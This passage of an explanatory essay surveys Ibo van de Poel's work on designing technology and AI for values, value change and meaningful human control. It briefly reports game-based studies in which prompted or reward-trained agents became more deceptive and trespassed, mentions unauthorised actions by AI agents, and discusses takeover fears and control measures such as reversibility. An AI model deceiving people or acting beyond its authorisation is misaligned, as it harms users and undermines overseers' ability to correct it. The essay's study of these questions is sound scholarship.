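The critics' example of Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system, is harder for van de Poel. Its designers meant it to protect Israeli lives. If Hamas finds a way to get missiles through, the system may no longer embody protection, even though its code hasn't changed. That depends on whether the new attacks belong to the "appropriate circumstances" in his definition, and he gives no rule for deciding. Klenk has the same difficulty with the word "normal".

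Van de Poel also accepts more of the critics' starting point than the word "embedding" suggests. In *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society* (2020), he argues that technology and society evolve together and that society's values can change in the process, so they cannot be a fixed foundation for design.

This mutual influence can also occur through generative AI. *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026) points out that designers now use generative AI tools to think up AI products. If a tool's defaults favour efficiency, they may influence what the designers intend.

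### Language models

Van de Poel wrote in 2020 that nobody could yet give artificial agents anything like ethical sensitivity, and he was unsure whether anyone ever would. He also claimed that social rules must be turned into code before agents can follow them. Both remarks predate capable language models. Developers can now write a moral instruction in ordinary English, and a model will often act on it.

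*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* discusses tests of this that use text adventure games, in which a player can lie, steal or kill to make progress. The benchmark contains 134 games and scores misconduct in thirteen categories. When researchers told GPT-4 to behave morally, it behaved better in every category except deception, where it was slightly worse. It did best overall when they also told it not to care about the games' achievements.

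The researchers also tested an agent that learned to play by collecting rewards. They added a second model that marked down immoral moves. The agent improved in ten categories but got worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but the results show how van de Poel's test could work in practice. The moral instruction resembles a technical norm, because someone wrote it to promote certain values and it mostly does. The evidence that the prompted agent embodied honesty is much weaker than the evidence for the other values.

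Recent work also claims that language models have values that no one deliberately gave them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that models learn people's implicit values along with their arguments, and so give ethical answers by default. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) concludes that they have an intrinsic value system that researchers can measure and align. In these papers, "value" roughly means a pattern in what a model says, whether good or bad. For van de Poel, a good pattern that a model only absorbed from its training text would not be an embodied value, but it could become one if developers then deliberately trained the model to preserve it.

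He would also need to know whether the pattern is stable. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research that applies psychological tests to language models, finds systematic value patterns and a persistent tilt towards Western liberal norms. It also finds evidence against the standard assumption in theories of human values that values are stable across situations. A good score on a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that a model will serve a value when people use it.

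Proper use is harder to define for a language model than for a dike, which has one main job, because people use language models for almost anything. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, argue that nobody can list all the possible uses and outputs of a general-purpose model, so no model can reach a fully aligned end state. It may make more sense to apply van de Poel's test to a particular product, such as a medical chatbot, than to the model behind it.

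The way an AI system could disembody a value is also a little different now. Developers usually keep a language model's internal settings fixed while people use it, so the model does not change them in conversation. But an agent built on a language model can change its behaviour by storing its experiences and writing programs for later use, as an agent called Voyager did in the game Minecraft.

Some recent work on alignment, the effort to make AI act according to human values, has moved closer to van de Poel's concern with whole systems. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and defined alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents. Van de Poel's 2020 paper was among the three they drew on most for their theme of how people and agents work together. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic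 Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) treats alignment as a question of governance and asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs.

### Risk and control

Van de Poel is sceptical of the most dramatic warnings about AI, such as Stephen Hawking's warning that it could end mankind and similar fears in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In his 2020 essay on the three perspectives, he thinks they are useful as early warnings but offer little help in developing AI better. Lists of values for designers are more helpful, in his view, but they can make control look easier than it is. Countries compete over AI economically and militarily, and some governments care much less than others about developing it responsibly. He would introduce AI through the same gradual experiments he recommends for other new technologies, though he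 concedes this may sound idealistic.

In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, Van de Poel (2023) called an AI takeover an intriguing worry but not a very realistic one for the foreseeable future. He saw more reason to worry about systems that are not intelligent enough for their tasks. The newest work he cites is from 2021, and his comparison is now less convincing because AI agents have become far more capable. Ahmed and colleagues count unauthorised actions by such agents among the harms that models now cause.

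In his main argument, Van de Poel distinguishes three sources of unintended consequences: carelessness, ignorance that even careful people could not have avoided, and indeterminacy, where the outcome still depends on future events. Designing for values mostly reduces carelessness. Ignorance and indeterminacy affect AI systems more than older technologies because AI systems keep changing after their release.

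Researchers in machine ethics want to solve this by giving AI its own moral abilities. Van de Poel objects that artificial moral intelligence is far from ready, and that if safe AI required it, there would be good reason for a moratorium on AI. He also expects that adding complex controls will produce new surprises. The abilities of language models have weakened the first objection, but the second has held up better. In the adventure games, the model meant to make the reward-driven agent more moral made its behavior worse in three categories.

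Van de Poel proposes to keep the evolution of AI systems under meaningful human control, which means that people have enough information, time and power to intervene. This requires what he calls meta-values, such as reversibility, transparency and accountability, which limit how a system may change. For example, a system could save earlier versions of itself so that its operators can restore one. Designers would have to ensure that the system cannot unlearn the meta-values. He leaves fairness and avoiding harm off the list because what they require depends more on context and is more likely to change.

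Van de Poel asks only that people can return an AI system to an earlier version, since it would be unrealistic to require that they also undo all the consequences of the later one.

He also wants designers to leave room for people to intervene and to use systems in their own way. Engineers often restrict users for safety. Some chainsaws, for example, run only if the user presses two switches, which keeps both hands away from the chain. He approves of that design but would not make it a model for AI, where people may need to respond to something that no designer expected. Giving users more freedom also creates more opportunities for misuse, which he thinks is sometimes worth accepting.

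By the time the chapter appeared, companies were releasing generative AI in almost the opposite way to his gradual approach. In 4TU.Ethics' *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* (2023), he called the speed worrying because companies trying to stay ahead of competitors have hardly any time to think about values. He complained that it was unclear how ChatGPT produced its texts and that it invented scientific references. He also mentioned chatbots that had suggested suicide to people.

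## What did his European research grant find out about changing values?

In Design for Values, a team works out early which values matter, but the product may stay in use for decades. Engineers built most of today's energy systems when few people thought about sustainability. Replacing them is slow and expensive, partly because companies and laws have developed around them. Van de Poel used his European grant to study this problem, which he thought the field had overlooked.

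The five-year grant would pay for three doctoral students and two postdoctoral researchers, according to TU Delft's *2.5 million euro ERC grant for Ibo van de Poel*. *Design for changing values*, the European Commission's project record on CORDIS, describes six lines of research. Three were mainly philosophical, covering what a value is, how values change, and how whole sociotechnical systems embody them. Two were about particular technologies. One covered energy, including French nuclear power and failed attempts to introduce tidal power in Britain, and the other covered household robots and voice assistants. The sixth developed tools and strategies for designers.

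### Five types of value change

Van de Poel distinguished five types of value change in a 2018 paper. The examples here come from two later papers from the project team: *Tracing Long-term Value Change in (Energy) Technologies* (2021) by de Wildt, van de Poel and Chappin, and *Value Change and Technological Design* (2023) by Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
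| A new value emerges | Sustainability became a widely recognised value in the late twentieth century |
| A value becomes relevant to a technology | Studies found that wind turbine noise can harm people's mental health, so designers now have reason to consider health |
| The priority of a value | Car designers once concentrated on the people inside the car, but now give more weight to pedestrians and cyclists |
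| The meaning of a value | People used to think of privacy more in terms of a space of their own, and now often think of personal data |
| The requirements that follow from a value | Refrigerator designers once took safety to require a coolant that cannot burn, and later a low risk of explosion |

Refrigerator makers had favoured CFCs, which do not burn, until the discovery of the hole in the ozone layer led to a ban. Flammable coolants then became attractive again, without anyone having to change their mind about the importance of safety. They were also less dangerous than before, because a modern refrigerator needs far less coolant than one from the 1930s.

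The types overlap somewhat. Van Der Weij and colleagues point out that the car example is a change of priority if passenger safety and pedestrian safety are separate values, but a change of requirements if both are part of a single value of safety.

### Values as tools

In *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (2022), van de Poel and Olya Kudina, also a philosopher at Delft, draw on John Dewey to explain why values change. They treat values as tools for judging situations. People carry these tools over from earlier experience and share them to some extent, but a tool that worked well for old problems may not work for new ones.

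Dewey used "value" to mean three things: an immediate reaction, such as disgust or delight; what people bring about when they judge what to do and act on that judgement; and a general idea, such as justice, that people take from one case to the next and treat as a hypothesis. Van de Poel and Kudina use the word only for these general ideas.

On their account, change begins with what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which something feels wrong but nobody can yet say what the problem is. People bring their existing values to it, and if those values conflict with their immediate reactions, they start to investigate. They try a solution and see whether it removes the trouble.

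Van de Poel and Kudina illustrate this with a hungry woman, Jane, who has four slices of bread to share with her brother Bob. She wants all four but thinks it would be unjust not to share. She decides that three slices for her and one for Bob would be fair, because she is much hungrier. Van de Poel and Kudina add that it would make sense to ask Bob. If the new interpretation applies only in that situation, they call it value dynamism. If many people reach similar conclusions in other situations, justice may come to mean distribution according to need, which they call value adaptation. In a society with no idea of fair sharing, repeated anger about food might eventually produce one, which would be value emergence.

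Van de Poel's example of an emerging value in AI is explainability. In *Understanding technology-induced value change*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, van de Poel (2022) describes it as a response to the opaqueness of machine learning. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application and nobody at the bank can say why. The applicant feels wronged, and she may still feel that something is missing even if the bank can show that the model is accurate, keeps her data private and treats men and women alike. After some argument, people conclude that she is owed reasons she can understand. If patients and job applicants have the same problem, the conclusion can spread and become a general value, which designers can then apply to a new system before anyone complains about it.

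It is debatable how new explainability is as a value. Judges gave reasons for their decisions long before machine learning, so it could be an adaptation of transparency or due process. Van de Poel himself calls it only "(somewhat) new". The right to be forgotten, which gained legal force in Europe in 2014, is similarly hard to classify. Van de Poel and Kudina call it adaptation but admit that one could argue for either of the other two kinds of change, since a British law of 1974 already allowed people to leave some criminal convictions behind. Even sustainability, their main case of emergence, has a long history, and the term dates from German forestry in 1713. Their theory seems better at explaining why a value gains importance at a certain time than at showing that it had no predecessor.

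In this theory, technology changes values indirectly, by creating situations that people then have to notice and interpret. For example, when Google introduced its camera-equipped glasses in 2013, it promised wearers control over their own data. This did not protect the people around them, who could not tell whether the glasses were recording. Some of them called the glasses the end of privacy, and the discussion that followed produced several new ideas of what privacy in public might involve.

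### Looking for value change in texts

De Wildt and colleagues tested whether value change shows up in the academic literature on energy. Searching for the name of a value misses many relevant articles, such as one about combining smart meter readings to protect privacy that never uses the word. It can also return irrelevant articles, since "private" may refer to ownership. They therefore used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. They gave it a few "anchor words" for each value, and it found related words.

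The articles came from Scopus, a database of academic publications, and the model used their titles, keywords and abstracts. The set on nuclear energy contained 21,731 articles. The researchers then calculated what share of each year's articles dealt with each value.

The researchers had expected sustainability to emerge in articles on energy policy in the 1980s, but the model detected it in the 1970s, well before authors began to use the word in the late 1980s. Sustainability now appears in more than 40 per cent of articles on energy policy. Efficiency and economic viability were almost always the first values discussed in the literature on an energy technology. Safety and security usually followed, and justice became a topic only in the 2010s.

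In articles on nuclear energy, economic viability was the most common value until the late 1980s, when safety overtook it. But new ideas did not always replace old ones. From the late 1980s more articles discussed passive safety, which relies on natural forces such as gravity to shut down a reactor, while work on systems that need an operator or electrical controls continued. Different understandings of privacy also coexisted.

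The study is good evidence of what researchers wrote about but weaker evidence of what society valued. An increase in articles on reactor safety could mean that safety mattered more, or that engineers had more safety innovations to report. The method also identifies only correlations. Safety became more prominent around the time construction of new reactors slowed, but de Wildt and colleagues cite research suggesting that American reactor orders had already largely stopped for other reasons.

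The early date for sustainability is also uncertain because it depends partly on words such as "renewable". After the oil crisis of 1973, a government could want renewable energy simply to import less oil, so some of those articles may have been about security of supply.

### Simulating a society

A simulation can test whether the pragmatist theory, if true, would produce familiar patterns. In *Modelling Value Change*, de Wildt and van de Poel (2024) built an artificial society whose members use technologies to meet their needs. The technologies cause moral problems as a side effect. People notice a problem if their society has a relevant value, or if the problem becomes severe. They can then give the value more weight, temporarily or permanently, or invent a better technology. Values that nobody uses gradually disappear.

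De Wildt and van de Poel ran the model 7,168 times with different settings. Societies that forgot their values quickly tended to notice problems only once they were severe, and had worse problems overall. Societies that resisted change coped badly when their needs changed suddenly. More open societies had fewer recognised problems but created more new ones and overlooked more. Sudden, large shifts in values tended to happen in societies with few values, often only two, and with about 30 per cent more moral problems than average.

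The model did not confirm one of De Wildt and van de Poel's predictions, that societies would get stuck with unacceptable technologies when values changed and innovation was low. This lock-in occurred under several combinations of settings, including one with a high rate of innovation. The model also could not reproduce the best-known kind of lock-in, in which people keep using a worse technology although a better one is available, because members of its simulated societies always choose an acceptable technology if they can.

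The model assumes that values help people notice problems early, so it is hardly surprising that forgetful societies do worse. The results on openness are more interesting because they depend on how technologies and values interact over time. De Wildt and van de Poel acknowledge that they often can't tell whether a result comes from the theory or from other choices in building the model. They also didn't compare the model with real-world data, so the simulation shows that the theory can generate these patterns, but not that real societies produce them in the same way.

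### Designing for values that may change

Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend that designers try to anticipate value change. Designers can do this by writing scenarios. 4TU.Ethics gives the example of self-driving cars. If people own their cars and remain in control, responsibility for accidents may become more important. If driverless cars become a form of public transport, people may care less about individual control and more about who has access. De Wildt and Schweizer, in *Exploring value change*, built scenarios for voice assistants and for gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population.

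Designers will still miss things, so they also need to monitor a technology after its introduction. Uber and similar apps needed to protect privacy, for example, but their use also led to sexual assaults on women. The companies took a while to respond with measures such as better driver screening and an emergency button. Small-scale trials, which van de Poel also recommends in his framework for experimental technology, might have revealed the danger sooner. The project team developed ValueMonitor, a tool that regularly searches texts for signs of changing values.

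Finally, designers can make later changes easier. An adaptable product can be altered, like a modular building its owners can rearrange. A flexible one can serve different values without alteration, like a thermostat that people can also set by hand. A value-robust design remains good enough if people's priorities change or they come to understand a value differently.

Van Der Weij and colleagues suggest finding a robust design by listing several possible sets of values and choosing the option with the best average score. But an option with a high average could still score very badly on one set. Requiring a minimum score on every set would fit better with their idea of "good enough". Designers would also have to guess which sets to include, so even this approach requires them to anticipate how values might change.

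### Do values change, or only beliefs about them?

Van de Poel held in his 2020 paper on AI that value depends on good reasons. If so, people who came to care about sustainability may just have discovered something that was already true. The pragmatist theory instead treats values as human tools, which can change.

In *Understanding value change*, Van de Poel (2022) considers two accounts of what values are. Realists think that values exist independently of what anyone thinks or wants. They can easily say that a whole society is mistaken, but they have trouble explaining how a value could change. Other philosophers base values on desires, which do change, but they have trouble criticising a society whose members desire something terrible. They can respond by counting only the desires that people would have under ideal conditions, but deciding which conditions are ideal already involves a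 value judgement.

Van de Poel suggests understanding value change as a change in justified beliefs about what is valuable. New experience can give people good reason to revise a belief even if the value itself has stayed the same. For a designer, the effect is similar to a change in the value itself, because a product based on the best judgement of its time may later prove unacceptable. This account fits the pragmatist theory fairly well, if the tools people use to judge situations are general beliefs that experience can support or undermine.

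His main example is the contraceptive pill in the Netherlands, where 40 per cent of women used it by 1976. Dutch doctors had been reluctant to prescribe earlier contraceptives because they were unreliable and could lead to abortions. The pill was reliable, and because women could also take it for medical reasons, using it was less taboo. Private attitudes to sex had already begun to change, and the pill helped turn this into a change in public morality.

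Van de Poel doubts that what is morally acceptable changed as well, because he sees no obvious factor that would justify such a change. But the pill greatly reduced the risk of an unwanted pregnancy, and that seems morally relevant. Someone whose view about exposing other people to serious risks never changed could still judge casual sex differently before and after the pill. Similarly, in the refrigerator case, the value of safety stayed the same while its requirements changed. So at least some value change is more than a change in belief, even if the most basic values are fixed.

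In *Not a Good Fix*, a 2023 paper on value change and disagreement, Klenk and van de Poel considered another theory, constitutivism. Constitutivists hold that some norms apply to everyone who acts, because following them is part of being an agent. As the paper's title indicates, Klenk and van de Poel rejected the theory. A general difficulty for such theories is explaining why values differ across periods and cultures, since the people in all of them are agents. A constitutivist can reply that only a few basic norms come from agency and the rest depend on circumstances, but then the theory explains little about most of the changes that matter to designers.

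### When should designers resist a change?

A change in a society's values may be progress, regress or morally neutral, and van de Poel says people may not know enough to tell which. Popularity doesn't settle the question, because people may go along with a norm they dislike if they think everyone else supports it. He cites surveys from countries such as Sudan and Burkina Faso in which few people approve of female genital cutting, although the practice is widespread. Designers therefore can't simply measure what a society appears to value and design for that.

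Elizabeth O'Neill (2022), in *Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change*, defends a cautious policy of favouring existing norms and practices until there is a good case against them. She starts from Helen Nissenbaum's idea that privacy depends on the norms of the setting in which people share information, so that medical details, for instance, should not pass from a doctor to an employer. O'Neill extends the idea to other values, with a procedure for re-evaluating existing practices.

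In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, van de Poel (2022) replies that O'Neill's approach may overlook some morally important effects of technology. He also thinks its conservatism can be a problem when people face a new kind of moral situation, such as climate change, or when technology reinforces historical injustice. O'Neill responds that her approach has ways to balance caution with the need for change. Both accept that norms sometimes have to change, so much of their dispute is about how strong the presumption against change should be.

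The pragmatist theory's own test is whether the new or revised value resolves the situation that caused the trouble. Van de Poel and Kudina say this depends largely on the external world, not just on what people believe. But they also say values can change during the inquiry, so people may end up judging the result by a different standard from the one they started with. If everyone got used to being filmed in restaurants, the unease would be gone, but it would be odd to conclude that the privacy problem had been solved. A majority may also feel that a matter is settled while a minority still suffers from it. The theory needs a further standard to rule out such cases.

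Van de Poel has asked whether some values should never change. He raised the question in Delft Design for Values' *How to Ensure that Changing Norms and Values Are Embedded* (2019), about genetic technology that could make human beings increasingly "manufactured". The question also matters for AI, because the project considered systems that could track changes in society's values and adapt to them on their own. Such a system could adapt to moral regress as easily as to moral progress. His meta-values, such as reversibility, would at least help people correct the system.

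### Concepts and experiences

New technology can also leave people unsure how to judge it. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022) argue in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* that this uncertainty helps explain why some technologies are so disruptive. They examine the contraceptive pill, the early pregnancy test and the idea of brain death. In the last case, people had to reconsider their concept of death as well as their values.

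In his 2025 article on generic and specific concepts, Van de Poel argues that some concepts resist deliberate revision. If this is also true of value concepts, designers may not be free to redefine privacy or fairness whenever a technology makes the old meaning inconvenient.

His newest project is about the reactions that start value change on the pragmatist account. The Dutch research council funded it in its 2025 round, according to Delft Design for Values' *NWO Funding Awarded for Moral Experiences and Design for Values*. Van de Poel will work with the philosopher James Hutton and the design researcher Pieter Desmet on "techno-moral experience", which is how people experience a technology emotionally and morally. Designers often lack methods for checking whether the values they aimed for are realised in practice. The three plan to adapt existing methods to include these experiences, test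 the methods in real design projects and turn the results into a toolkit.
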